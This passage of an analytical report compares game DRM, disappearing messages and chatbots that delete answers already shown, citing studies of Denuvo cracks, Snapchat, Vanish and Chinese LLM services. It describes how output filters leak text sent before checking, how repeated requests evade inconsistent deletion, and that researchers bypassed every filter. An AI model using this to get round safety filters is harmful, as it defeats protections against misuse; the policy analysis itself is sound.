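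The gain went to lower-selling albums, whose sales rose by 30% in the working paper and 40% in the published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*. Top-selling albums gained nothing. Zhang's explanation is that sharing helps people discover music they wouldn't otherwise have heard, which famous artists don't need.

She tested this explanation with artists who had recorded for more than one company, such as Al Green, who had albums with both EMI and Universal. When EMI dropped its DRM, the lower-selling albums that its artists had made for other companies also sold more. The convenience of EMI's DRM-free files would not explain this by itself, because the other companies' albums still had DRM. The result fits the idea that people discovered an artist through a shared EMI track and then bought the artist's other albums.

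EMI did not drop DRM at random, so the decision might have come just as its sales were about to rise for some other reason, although Zhang found no upward trend beforehand. Barney Wragg, who was responsible for the decision at EMI, told her that DRM made music cumbersome to use and that no form of it could protect against "flagrant piracy". Locking the downloads inconvenienced paying customers but could prevent little piracy, because EMI's CDs had no encryption and anyone could copy one to a computer and share the files.

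The two studies are more compatible than their headline findings suggest, because they looked at works at different stages of their commercial lives. Volckmann measured the effect of a new game losing its protection during its most profitable weeks. The albums Zhang studied all dated from before 2007, so most were well past their launch, and unprotected copies were already in circulation. DRM can protect revenue by keeping a work scarce for a short time, but it can reduce revenue when the work is no longer scarce.

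### Denuvo in 2026

At the end of 2025, pirates developed a new kind of bypass that ended, at least for a time, the short period of scarcity Denuvo had given new games. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that it let them play Denuvo games on the day of release in early 2026. Irdeto, the company behind Denuvo, promised a countermeasure in March. By April, gaming sites were reporting that pirates had bypassed Denuvo in every single-player game that used it.

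The bypasses were inconvenient because users had to turn off some Windows security features. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) notes that some players didn't want to give a hacker's software such deep access to their computers. They waited for conventional cracks instead. An anonymous cracker known as voices38 supplied many of these, including five on one day in September.

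Denuvo sued voices38 in a California federal court on September 14, listing 26 games. The company doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. It asked for damages and an order covering both existing and future games. Voices38 had released more cracks by the time the case became public, and responded on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal". In early October, Denuvo was still trying to identify the defendant, according to Wilson in *Denuvo seeks to unmask ‘voices38’ in ongoing DRM‑cracking lawsuit*.

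The lawsuit did seem to scare off another group. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported on September 28 that a group known for the new bypasses had shut down after a member cited the legal risk. Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, an Italian report on the closure, added that cracks for Denuvo games continued to appear. Legal action can reduce the number of people willing to break a system, as it did with pay television, but existing cracks stay in circulation.

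These events make Volckmann's estimates a poor guide to what Denuvo earns for a publisher now. The games he studied came out when Denuvo usually remained uncracked at launch. If pirates can play a game on the first day, his estimate of a 20% loss applies, and Denuvo protects almost nothing. The actual loss may be smaller, because some people who would use a convenient crack won't use one that requires them to weaken their computer's security.

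### What delay is worth

The Denuvo figures can be turned into a general estimate of what delay is worth. Suppose that the value of a work to a copier halves every h weeks. After a delay of T weeks, the share that remains is 2^(−T/h), and the delay has protected the rest:

1 − 2^(−T/h)

If value halves every three weeks, it halves four times during twelve weeks of protection. One-sixteenth is left, so the delay has protected about 94% of the value.

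A half-life of three weeks also matches Volckmann's results well. If a crack at release costs 20% of revenue, a crack six weeks later, after two half-lives, should cost a quarter as much, which is the 5% he found. At twelve weeks the formula gives 1.25%, close to his "nearly zero". This suggests that three weeks is a realistic half-life for a PC game, though it doesn't prove that game sales follow the formula exactly.

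The same delay is worth much less if the value lasts longer:

| Time for the value to halve | Protected by a one-week delay | Protected by a twelve-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 21% | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.6% | 27% |
| 5 years | 0.3% | 3% |
| Never halves | 0% | 0% |

Instructions for a chemical or biological weapon belong near the bottom of the table. A delay can still help if defenders use the time, for example, to develop a vaccine or improve the screening of DNA orders. The instructions then lose value at a rate that depends on how fast the defenders work.

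Code that exploits a software flaw is closer to a game. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive the fix every month, a three-month delay protects seven-eighths of those that were vulnerable at the start. A developer could get this protection by withholding the code until the fix is widely installed. Withdrawing the code a few seconds after displaying it does not delay a user who has saved it, so T in the formula is zero and the half-life makes no difference.

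### Slowing ordinary users

Supporters of DRM often answer the darknet argument by saying that protection only has to slow down ordinary users, not stop experts. This has sometimes worked. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control software displayed a fault message every few months, with an instruction to phone technical support. The company then checked the customer's licence before giving out a password. A customer who understood the system could have defeated it easily, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who made the call.

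Other companies displayed the registered owner's name in the program's toolbar. A pirate could register under a false name, but an honest customer would hesitate to give a colleague a copy that displayed their own name. Neither method had to be technically strong, because it was meant to influence people who weren't trying to defeat it.

The Denuvo study offers more limited support. Games cracked in the first week still kept about 80% of their expected revenue, so most buyers paid when a free copy was available. That revenue didn't depend on the protection, which had already failed. Those customers presumably paid because they preferred to be honest, wanted updates or didn't trust pirated software. DRM protects only the remaining 20% or so, and only until it is cracked.

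The defence could apply to AI misuse where harm adds up across many people who act on impulse. A teenager who asks an image generator for a humiliating picture of a classmate may not have planned to save it, and may lose interest if it disappears. If 1,000 such users would each cause one unit of harm, a control that stops 900 of them prevents 90% of the total. But if one more user, determined enough to get past the control, would cause 10,000 units, the control prevents only 900 of 11,000 units, or about 8%.

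Withdrawal is also a weaker obstacle than DRM for ordinary users, because anyone can take a screenshot or photograph a chat window. Most people can't break a game's protection themselves, so they have to find and trust someone else's crack. Withdrawal works only if the user doesn't expect the deletion, or doesn't care enough to spend a second preparing for it, and if nobody circulates a program that saves the answers automatically.

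## Disappearing messages in design statements, enforcement and user studies

Disappearing messages are more like withdrawing a chatbot's answer than DRM is, because the app deletes something the recipient has already read. When Signal launched the feature in 2016, moxie0 warned against relying on it where "your contact is your adversary". jimio (2021) repeated the warning in *Embrace ephemerality with default disappearing messages*, when Signal let users set a timer for all new chats, and it is still on Signal's help page.

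### What a timer deletes

In Signal, the sender's countdown starts when they send the message, and the recipient's starts when they read it. When a countdown ends, the app on that device deletes its copy from the disk. The recipient's copy of an unread message can therefore outlast the sender's. Users can choose any countdown up to four weeks, and changing it affects only later messages. WhatsApp began with a fixed period of seven days. WhatsApp (2020) explained that this would keep a shopping list or a shop's address available while the user needed it.

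A timer depends on every device running an app that obeys it, and it doesn't affect copies outside that app. EFF tested several messaging apps for leftovers, and WhatsApp listed others on its help page, which WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp releases details about disappearing messages* and AppleInsider's *WhatsApp advises disappearing messages don't always vanish from view* summarized:

| Copy | What happens when the time is up |
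|---|---|
| Message in the chat | The app deletes it |
| Quotation in someone's reply | An excerpt can remain, of about 70 characters in Signal and 115 in WhatsApp |
| Message forwarded to a chat without a timer | It remains |
| Backup made before the deadline | It can contain the message, though WhatsApp deletes the message when the user restores the backup |
| Photo that WhatsApp saved automatically to the phone's gallery | It remains |
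| Screenshot, or photograph taken with another phone | It remains |

Most of these copies don't require hostile intent. WhatsApp advised people to use disappearing messages only with "trusted individuals", but a trusted friend who quotes a message in a reply or backs up their phone every night may still keep part of a conversation without meaning to.

### The Snapchat case

Snapchat users sent photos and videos, called snaps, and chose how long the recipient could view each one, from one to ten seconds. The company said that a snap then "disappears forever". From October 2012 to October 2013, its website also told users that nobody could view an image after the time ran out.

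In May 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, charged Snapchat with deceiving its users. The privacy group EPIC had filed a complaint the year before, after a researcher found that people could retrieve photos that should have vanished, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Snapchat Settlement* (2015).

Recipients could keep a snap without much skill. The app stored videos in a part of the phone that other software could read, so a recipient could connect the phone to a computer and copy the file. The FTC says this method was widely known by December 2012 and that Snapchat took almost a year to fix the flaw. A security researcher had also warned the company in June 2012 that it would be "pretty easy" to write a tool that logged in to Snapchat's service and ignored the timer. By the following spring, other developers were offering such apps in Apple's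 and Google's app stores, and people downloaded them millions of times.

Snapchat also promised to tell the sender if the recipient took a screenshot. On iPhones running older versions of iOS, the recipient could prevent the notice by double-pressing the Home button. The notice was therefore least reliable against the recipients a sender had most reason to worry about, those who had looked up how to avoid it.

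Snapchat settled without admitting or denying the charges, and it paid no fine. The final order, the FTC's *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc.*, took effect in December 2014. It bars the company from misstating how completely it deletes messages or how well it can detect screenshots, and requires a privacy programme that an outside assessor must review every two years for 20 years. A violation could cost the company up to $16,000.

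The order regulates what Snapchat tells people and does not require it to make its messages impossible to save. The National Law Review's *Snapchat Settles Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Charges* reports that the FTC's chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, explained that the agency was not holding Snapchat liable for what unrelated developers did. But once Snapchat knew that others were widely marketing tools that defeated its promises, it had to change those promises. By the same reasoning, an AI company should be careful about telling customers that it has "removed" an answer if it knows that many people use software that saves answers as they arrive.

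### How Snapchat's users treated screenshots

*Sex, Lies, or Kittens?* (Roesner, Gill and Kohno, 2014) surveyed 127 adult Snapchat users and gives a rough idea of how many ordinary recipients save something before it disappears. It recruited them mainly through social media and university e-mail lists. About 82% were aged 18 to 24, over two-thirds were men, and many considered themselves knowledgeable about computer security.

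Most respondents did not believe Snapchat's promise. When asked whether a technical expert could recover expired snaps from a phone, 79% knew or thought it was possible, and 14% thought it wasn't. The majority was right, because at the time the app left expired snaps on the phone and only renamed the files and stopped showing them.

About 47% of respondents had taken a screenshot of a snap, and 53% said someone had screenshotted one of theirs. Few people were angry about it, but amusement and indifference were more common. However, 10% admitted taking a screenshot to embarrass the sender.

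These figures count people who had ever taken a screenshot. Someone who saved one snap in a thousand counts the same as someone who saved every snap, so most snaps may have disappeared as intended. Only five respondents had photographed a snap with a separate camera, but users had little reason to do this when they could take a screenshot by pressing two buttons. The survey doesn't show how many would have used a camera if screenshots had been impossible.

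The timer did influence behaviour, partly because senders used it to signal what they wanted. Almost half of respondents varied the time according to the content or the recipient. One described a "tacit agreement" that a ten-second snap was an invitation to take a screenshot, and others chose shorter times for pictures they didn't want anyone to keep. Friends often won't want to ignore such a signal, although any recipient can easily do so.

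The respondents' caution also limited the harm. A third avoided sending some kind of sensitive content because they feared that the recipient would take a screenshot, whereas only 3% gave this reason for avoiding ordinary content. About 39% said that learning that experts could recover snaps had changed, or would change, how they used Snapchat. These are self-reports, some of them hypothetical, from a small, non-random sample. They still suggest that people's beliefs about deletion affect what they send. If so, a false promise of deletion can do harm by making people less careful.

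### Vanish and the attackers who recorded everything

An app's timer can't delete a copy that an e-mail provider has archived. *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) tried to make every such copy unreadable at once by destroying the encryption key instead of the message. In its example, Ann e-mails a friend about a possible divorce and doesn't want her husband's lawyer to obtain the e-mail later.

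Vanish encrypted the message with a random key and split the key into shares, with a set number of shares needed to rebuild it. It scattered the shares over a file-sharing network of about a million computers, which routinely discarded stored data after eight hours. Once too many shares were gone, nobody could read the message, including Ann and her friend. The message was meant to stay unreadable even if an attacker later obtained the encrypted copy and all of Ann's passwords.

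Geambasu and colleagues assumed that Ann and her friend trusted each other, because no system could stop the friend from printing the e-mail. They also assumed that attackers would not know which message they wanted until after it had expired. An attacker would therefore have to collect key shares for everyone's messages all the time, which the team estimated would cost about $860,000 a year.

In 2010, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* how to recover more than 99% of Vanish messages for $5,900 a year. They joined the network under a large number of false identities. The network gave each new member copies of the data stored by its neighbours, so each false identity needed to stay in one position for only about three minutes and could visit 160 positions in eight hours.

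The mathematics of key-splitting also favoured them. If a key has n shares, k of them are enough to rebuild it, and an attacker records each share independently with probability p, the chance of recovering the message is:

the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares from n. Vanish split each key into ten shares by default, and seven were enough to read a message. An attacker who records half the shares can read about 17% of messages, while one who records 80% can read 88%, and one who records 90% can read almost 99%. The designers had approximated this curve with a straight line, so they underestimated how much an attacker would gain from recording a few more shares.

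Wolchok and colleagues doubted that a public network could ever be secure enough for Vanish. A private network would keep out false members, but users would have to trust whoever ran it, which Vanish was meant to avoid. The researchers also warned that users who believed Vanish was deleting their e-mails might write more freely or stop deleting old ones themselves. Evidence from Snapchat users later gave this concern some support.

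Although the sender and recipient both cooperated, a third party defeated Vanish by recording everything before the deadline, without needing to know which messages would matter. A user's own computer can now make this kind of automatic recording too.

### Signal and Windows Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it in a database the user can search. Microsoft withdrew it after strong criticism, then brought back a revised version a year later. A disappearing message on the screen could still end up in the database.

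jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, describes Signal's response. On Windows 11, Signal's desktop app now marks its window with the DRM setting that turns screenshots of streamed films black. Recall and ordinary screenshot programs then capture nothing. The setting can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor eyesight, so Signal lets users turn it off after a warning.

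DRM usually restricts the person who owns the computer, but here it serves that person. It works because Windows enforces the setting and the user doesn't want to get around it. The protection covers only one computer, so the other person in the chat can still take screenshots. In its post, Signal also expects a larger threat from AI agents that are built into operating systems and have broad permission to read what other apps display.

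Recall also weakens the argument that withdrawing a chatbot's answer will at least work on users who didn't plan to save it. If Recall is switched on, it could capture an answer in an ordinary browser window before the provider deletes it, leaving the user with a copy they made no effort to keep. Microsoft excludes private browsing windows from Recall by default.

### View-once messages and the dispute over DRM

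WhatsApp's View Once feature lets people send a photo, video or voice message that the recipient can open only once. The app also tries to stop the recipient from saving, forwarding or screenshotting it. Tal Be'ery, a security researcher and co-founder of the cryptocurrency wallet company Zengo, has found four ways to download the file before it disappears, according to SecurityWeek's *Researcher Discovers 4th WhatsApp View Once Bypass; Meta Won’t Patch*. People were already using one of them when Zengo issued a warning in September 2024.

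WhatsApp fixed the first three. Its owner, Meta, declined to fix the fourth because it requires an altered version of the app. Meta said that View Once was for people who trust each other, and that a recipient could film the screen with another phone anyway. Be'ery replied that Meta had fixed the earlier methods even though they also involved altered apps.

Be'ery wants WhatsApp to use DRM, as Netflix does, and to say openly that this doesn't protect against cameras. Meta objects that DRM is a poor fit for a private messenger because it needs a server to decide who receives the decryption keys, and that attackers can break DRM too. Both sides accept that nothing will stop a camera, but they disagree about whether blocking digital copies is still worthwhile.

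There is a good case for blocking software that saves disappearing messages. A downloaded file is a perfect copy, and Be'ery says that an attacker could put the method into a browser extension for many people to use. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp flaw allows bypassing the View Once media privacy feature* notes that Chrome extensions to bypass View Once already existed before Zengo's 2024 report. Such extensions let a merely curious recipient do what once took an expert, as apps that ignored the timer did for Snapchat's users. But this case applies mainly to photos and videos, because a photograph of a text message preserves everything that matters.

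### Who the feature protects against

Wolchok and colleagues described the ideal user of self-destructing messages as someone "trustworthy, but lazy", who would delete a message if asked but probably won't get round to it. A timer deletes the message for them, so a careless friend leaves fewer messages exposed, and anyone who later gets hold of the phone finds fewer.

*Self-destructing messages don't protect against the recipient*, a post by Falkvinge on a privacy company's blog, describes the feature's sole purpose as keeping messages from later readers. In its example, Alice sends Bob something private but legal. The police then seize Bob's phone over a crime he didn't commit, and Alice's message becomes part of a public court file. If the message had already expired, the police would not have found it on the phone.

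Recent cases show why the copy on the phone matters. In October 2026 a US grand jury demanded Signal's records on four phone numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal handed over only the time the user created it and the date they last connected, according to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). Investigators who want the messages themselves therefore have to look elsewhere. Mazurov's *How Did the Feds Get Into Anti-ICE Activists’ Signal Messages?* (2026) reports that US immigration investigators relied on Signal messages to build a case against protesters.

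*FBI says Russian spies now trick Signal users* (Constantin, 2026) describes an FBI warning about spies who persuade people to reveal the key to their Signal backups, which opens the full message history. A short disappearing-message timer leaves fewer messages in that history, although a backup may include messages that had not yet expired.

Deleting messages that are official records can deprive the public of information it has a right to, even if the officials who exchanged them are happy for them to disappear. In November 2026 Jamie Raskin, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, demanded that the Justice Department, the FBI and other agencies preserve their messages (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Raskin Puts DOJ, FBI, DHS, ICE, and Bureau of Prisons on Notice*, 2026). He also wanted them to investigate whether anyone had deleted records of official business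 (Associated Press, *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized*, 2026).

### Chat histories and harmful requests

A chatbot user's own chat history is the AI case that most resembles disappearing messages. Someone who has asked about an illness or a divorce may want the conversation deleted before anyone else uses their phone. Because the user wants the deletion, nobody needs to stop them from copying the conversation, and a timer can delete it for users who would forget.

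The comparison is imperfect because Signal can't read its users' messages, whereas a chatbot provider normally receives the conversation in readable form to answer it. Deleting the chat from the phone doesn't delete the provider's copy. To offer the same protection, the provider would also have to delete that copy and any backups, and a court might order it not to. A provider that removes a chat only from the user's screen does roughly what Snapchat did when it renamed the files.

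A user who seeks instructions for a weapon corresponds to the adversary in Signal's warning. They may benefit from deletion, because a developer that erases the conversation everywhere destroys its own evidence of who asked and how much they learned. A developer that withdraws a harmful answer therefore has good reason to keep a copy for its investigators, although a privacy feature should leave no copy.

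## Measurements of chatbots that delete answers already shown

Several chatbot services have removed answers from the screen while users were reading them. Unlike with a disappearing message, the user didn't ask for the deletion and usually has only seconds before it happens. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and users who noticed text vanishing, but one study also recorded what the services sent to the user's device.

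### Reports of vanishing answers

404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes an exchange that took place soon after Microsoft added a button for its Copilot chatbot to Windows. A user asked what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot explained that it expresses admiration, usually for large buttocks, then stopped in mid-sentence, deleted its answer and suggested a different topic. The article quotes the deleted definition, so somebody had kept a copy.

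Copilot may no longer work this way. Microsoft (2026) says in a product note that classifiers check both prompts and responses and may occasionally miss something harmful, but the note doesn't mention deleting text that users have already seen.

The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store in January 2025. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the chatbot displayed paragraphs about the Tiananmen Square massacre or the treatment of the Uyghur minority, then replaced them with a message suggesting another subject.

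A few days later, *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025) compared DeepSeek's answers in Chinese and English. Questions in Chinese mostly produced refusals or official slogans, which left little to delete. In English, DeepSeek wrote detailed answers and removed several of them about two seconds after finishing, including 677 words on the detention camps in Xinjiang and 800 words on Tibet. Li quoted from the deleted answers and advised readers to save theirs quickly.

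Users could see the answer while the model was writing it, as well as for the two seconds between its completion and its deletion. If the service produced 30 words a second, the 677-word answer would take about 23 seconds to appear, so its first line would be visible for about 25 seconds. Someone reading four words a second could read roughly 100 words in that time, or 15% of the answer, and a screen recording would capture all of it.

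Meyer also ran a small model derived from DeepSeek's on a laptop, and it answered questions about both Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It wasn't the same as the online model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deletion. But a company that deletes answers on its own website can't do so when a model runs on someone else's computer.

### Complaints about Google AI Studio

Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models, seems to have switched from cutting off answers that trigger its safety filter to removing them entirely. The evidence is user reports. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users say that the filter used to stop an answer at the point where it triggered and leave the earlier text on the screen, but that from about March 10, 2026, the whole answer disappeared. A user in another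 thread, *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*, said the answer disappeared after about a second.

Some of the deleted text was apparently harmless. One user said the chatbot completed an answer to a prompt about a child eating ice cream with his mother in a café, and the answer then vanished. A reply that other participants treated as Google's said the filtering seemed to be "working as intended" and asked for a recording of the problem.

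One user had a screen recording and quoted the last lines visible before the deletion. That user found it inconvenient to keep recording answers, and another objected that capturing an unpredictable deletion would mean recording every session. Most of these users weren't recording, even though they badly wanted to keep their text. Deletion can therefore stop users from keeping an answer when they don't know which one will vanish, but a person who asks for weapon instructions knows which answer to record.

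The change may improve safety, because stopping an answer midway leaves any harmful opening on the screen. But the writers who complained also lost the harmless part of their stories, so they couldn't continue from where the answer stopped. According to *Content blocked bug*, a third thread, a blocked answer still uses tokens, which paying customers are charged for. Users can't see what triggered the filter, so they often generate the answer again and hope for a different result.

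*The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of nine models, four of them Chinese, using questions about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared and then disappeared. The testers had saved DeepSeek's visible reasoning a few seconds after asking whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. It showed that the chatbot had found 29 search results and opened five pages, including reports of closed accounts. One small group ran the test on a single night, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

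### Comparing network traffic with the screen

A person watching the screen can't tell how much of a deleted answer reached their device. To find out, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues compared the data that Chinese LLM services sent with the text their websites displayed. They presented the study, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026.

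The team tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company), Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and Qwen (from Alibaba). With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions on sensitive subjects and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, which gave 240 queries. They ran every query five times on every service between March 9 and 16, 2025, for a total of 6,000 tests.

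To imitate an ordinary user, a program typed each query into a new chat one character at a time. It saved the text that appeared while the researchers recorded and decrypted the traffic between their own computer and the service. If the traffic contained an answer and the screen showed an error, the service had sent the answer before hiding it.

The services could search the web before answering, so they could block a query at several stages. Some blocked it as soon as it arrived, which the study calls input blocking. Some blocked it after the search but before the answer. Some blocked it after they had begun sending the answer, which the study calls output blocking. Across all stages, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

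### What reached the user's device

When output blocking occurred, every service had already sent part or all of the answer. The clearest example is Qwen's response to "Who is the leader of China?" The traffic contained a complete two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping and describing his position, but the screen showed a connection error message with a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

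| Service | Sent to the device before or despite the block | Shown on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | The full answer | Only part of it, sometimes one or two words |
| DeepSeek | Nearly a full-length answer, on average | Sometimes the answer for a moment, then an error message |
| Qwen | Nearly a full-length answer, on average | Sometimes the answer for a moment, then an error message |
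| Kimi | A less complete answer | Sometimes the answer for a moment, then an error message |
| Doubao (rarely blocked outputs) | Most of the answer, then a refusal | A refusal, with a notice suggesting another topic |

Baidu-Chat's method falls between withholding and withdrawal. The service withheld most of the answer from ordinary visitors, but it sent the whole text to their computers, where a program that reads incoming data could save it. A developer that wants to withhold text from technically capable people has to stop it on its own servers, because text hidden in the browser has already reached the user's computer.

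When a service blocked a response after searching, the links had usually reached the device already. Kimi's searches returned an average of 27 links per query and DeepSeek's returned 18. For someone researching a censored subject, the links may be more useful than the chatbot's summary. The same could be true for someone seeking dangerous information if a service removes its answer after sending the sources.

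### Why the same query had different results

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same queries at the input stage in all five runs. For example, all four blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 whenever the researchers asked it in Chinese. Input blocking leaked nothing because the model had not yet written an answer.

Output blocking was much less consistent. The study counted 349 output-blocked queries, treating the same query on two services as two cases. Only 29 of them, or about 8%, were output-blocked in all five runs.

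The filters did not necessarily miss forbidden text in the other 92% of cases. A model words its answer differently each time, so it may mention a sensitive fact in one run and leave it out in the next. Ablove and colleagues found that blocking was most consistent when a correct answer almost had to include something sensitive, such as Xi's name. In some of the remaining runs, the service may have blocked the query after the search instead, or the model may have given an evasive answer that contained nothing for the filter to remove.

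Because Kimi deletes answers inconsistently, a user who didn't save the first answer can ask again and may get one that stays on the screen. In five runs of each query, Kimi blocked the outputs of 82 queries a total of 203 times, or about 2.5 times per query. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of deletion, at least one of five answers would stay on the screen about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and some would fail at another stage, but it suggests that deletion needs to come with a limit on repeated requests.

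The researchers also managed to get past the input and output filters for every query that the services had blocked.

These services also leave information out of answers, which is harder to see than deletion. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek with 646 politically sensitive prompts, and only 12 led to an error or an empty reply. But 11.1% of the valid answers contained none of the topic's keywords, even though those words appeared in the model's reasoning. A user can save the omitted information only if the service displays the reasoning. AIthropology Lab's testers saved information this way.

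### Why a service would send text before checking it

Speed is the most obvious reason to show an answer before a filter has read all of it. A chatbot that waits for the filter leaves the user with an empty screen, perhaps for 20 seconds or more if the answer is long. Microsoft acknowledges in its guide *content streaming* that its asynchronous filter trades some safety for speed. A company competing for users has an incentive to make that trade, especially if it thinks showing an answer briefly is harmless.

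A filter may also need most of the answer to judge it. An answer about tensions between China and the United States can begin with trade and only later reach the territorial disputes that led Baidu-Chat to block it. This could explain why DeepSeek and Qwen sent nearly complete answers before blocking them. Another possibility is that their filters needed less text but ran more slowly than the model, and the traffic doesn't show which explanation is right. Some newer classifiers judge text as the model writes it, which reduces the need to wait for the end.

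Checking only the query would avoid the leak, but a harmless-looking question can produce a forbidden answer. Training the model to avoid sensitive subjects isn't reliable enough either. When the researchers asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang, four of the five answers mentioned reports of an extramarital affair, and one called the dismissal a normal change of personnel. A company that faces penalties for such answers has good reason to filter the model's answers as well.

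Chinese law also treats removal as a proper response. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) make providers responsible for what their services generate. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping its generation or transmission, or removing it. The provider must also correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty begins when the provider discovers the content, so a company that deletes an answer two seconds after its filter flags it can argue that it acted promptly, even if the user had already read it.

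A later national standard discourages companies from refusing more questions. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, but to answer all others. At least 90% of the model's sampled raw outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, so a model can meet the standard while up to 10% of its sampled answers contain something the provider would have to remove. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud division helped draft the standard. The standard came too late to explain what the services did in March 2025, but it gives them a reason to keep filtering outputs.

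### How far the findings apply to weapon instructions

The finding most likely to apply outside politics is that a service loses control of text it sends before checking, because this follows from the order of the steps. If a chatbot streams instructions for a weapon and the filter reacts only near the end, the user's device has already received most of the instructions.

Ablove and colleagues chose questions to trigger Chinese political censorship, so their percentages don't apply to a filter trained to recognize weapon instructions, which could be more consistent or react sooner. Partial weapon instructions may also be less useful than a partial political answer, because they may not work if an essential step is missing, whereas the name of a country's leader is useful on its own.

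Deleting an answer after it has been shown can satisfy a censor but fail to prevent a serious attack. A government that wants few people to read about Tiananmen gets most of what it wants if deletion stops 95 out of 100 readers. The other five may already know the history, and could find it on foreign websites. With weapon instructions, the readers most likely to save the text before it disappears include the ones the developer most wants to stop.

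Another limitation is the age of the data. The researchers call their work a snapshot and note that all five services had changed since January 2025. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Kimi 1.0 and Qwen2.5-Max, which newer models have since replaced. Smaller tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same kinds of blocking, but the study reports no tests from mainland China, where the censorship rules apply. AIthropology Lab's test suggests that some services still delete answers, but doesn't show how much text they send before deleting it.

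### What deletion may still achieve

Deletion probably reduces how much casual readers learn, but less for short answers than for long ones, because a reader can take in a name or a definition before it vanishes. The study didn't measure this effect because it used a program instead of human readers. Researchers could test it directly by showing people answers that vanish after different delays and then asking what they remember.

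Deleting an answer also signals to the user that the service considers the subject off limits. A person who asked out of curiosity might stop there. But deletions can also attract attention, and social media users posted many examples of DeepSeek's in January 2025. Users may also learn to save the next answer, as Li advised. Qwen and Baidu-Chat sometimes left an answer on the screen with a warning, which can send a signal without deleting anything. The study recorded these messages but not how people reacted to them.

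The filter's decision can also create a record for the provider to act on. The traffic from Doubao and Baidu-Chat included risk labels that matched some or all of their blocks, and all five services sent usage data to monitoring systems. The researchers couldn't see how the companies used this information on their servers. China's rules require providers to keep records of users' illegal activities and report them, and Microsoft may suspend Copilot users for serious or repeated violations. For weapons misuse, identifying the account may be more useful than removing the answer from the screen. If the provider blocked the text before sending it, it would get the same record without giving the user the answer.

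## Audits of takedown and tracing for AI-generated images

When a social network removes a sexual fake of a real person or a fake video of a politician, it can still limit the harm by keeping that copy from everyone who hasn't seen it yet, whereas deleting a chatbot's answer affects only one user's screen.

Under the usual method, takedown on notice, the person depicted finds the image and reports its address, and the platform decides whether to remove it. The DMCA, a US copyright law, requires platforms to promptly remove copyrighted material after a valid notice. Until recently no federal law required this for intimate images, so most victims depended on each platform's own rules.

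### A test of two ways to report an image

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, compared two ways of reporting images on X, formerly Twitter. They used AI to make nude images of five fictional women, and checked with facial-recognition and image-search services that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, for a total of 50 posts. Posing as the women, the researchers then reported half the posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement.

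| | Copyright report | Nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images X removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Posting accounts X suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The sample is smaller than it looks because X removed all the copies of one woman's image within minutes of each other, which suggests it handled them as a batch. If each route led to only five independent decisions, X's true removal rate for nudity reports could be as high as 45%. But the difference between the routes is unlikely to be due to chance, since a split of five out of five against none out of five would occur less than 1% of the time if they were equally effective.

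The audit could measure speed and completeness because the researchers knew where every image was, which a real victim would not know. The posts also averaged only about eight views, so the results don't show how X treats an image that is spreading quickly.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law, even though every copyright report in the audit led to removal. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can file a claim for a selfie but usually not for a picture that a former partner took. She must also give her name and address, which X passes on to the person who posted the image. In a companion paper, *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the DMCA is ineffective for intimate images.

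### The 48-hour rule

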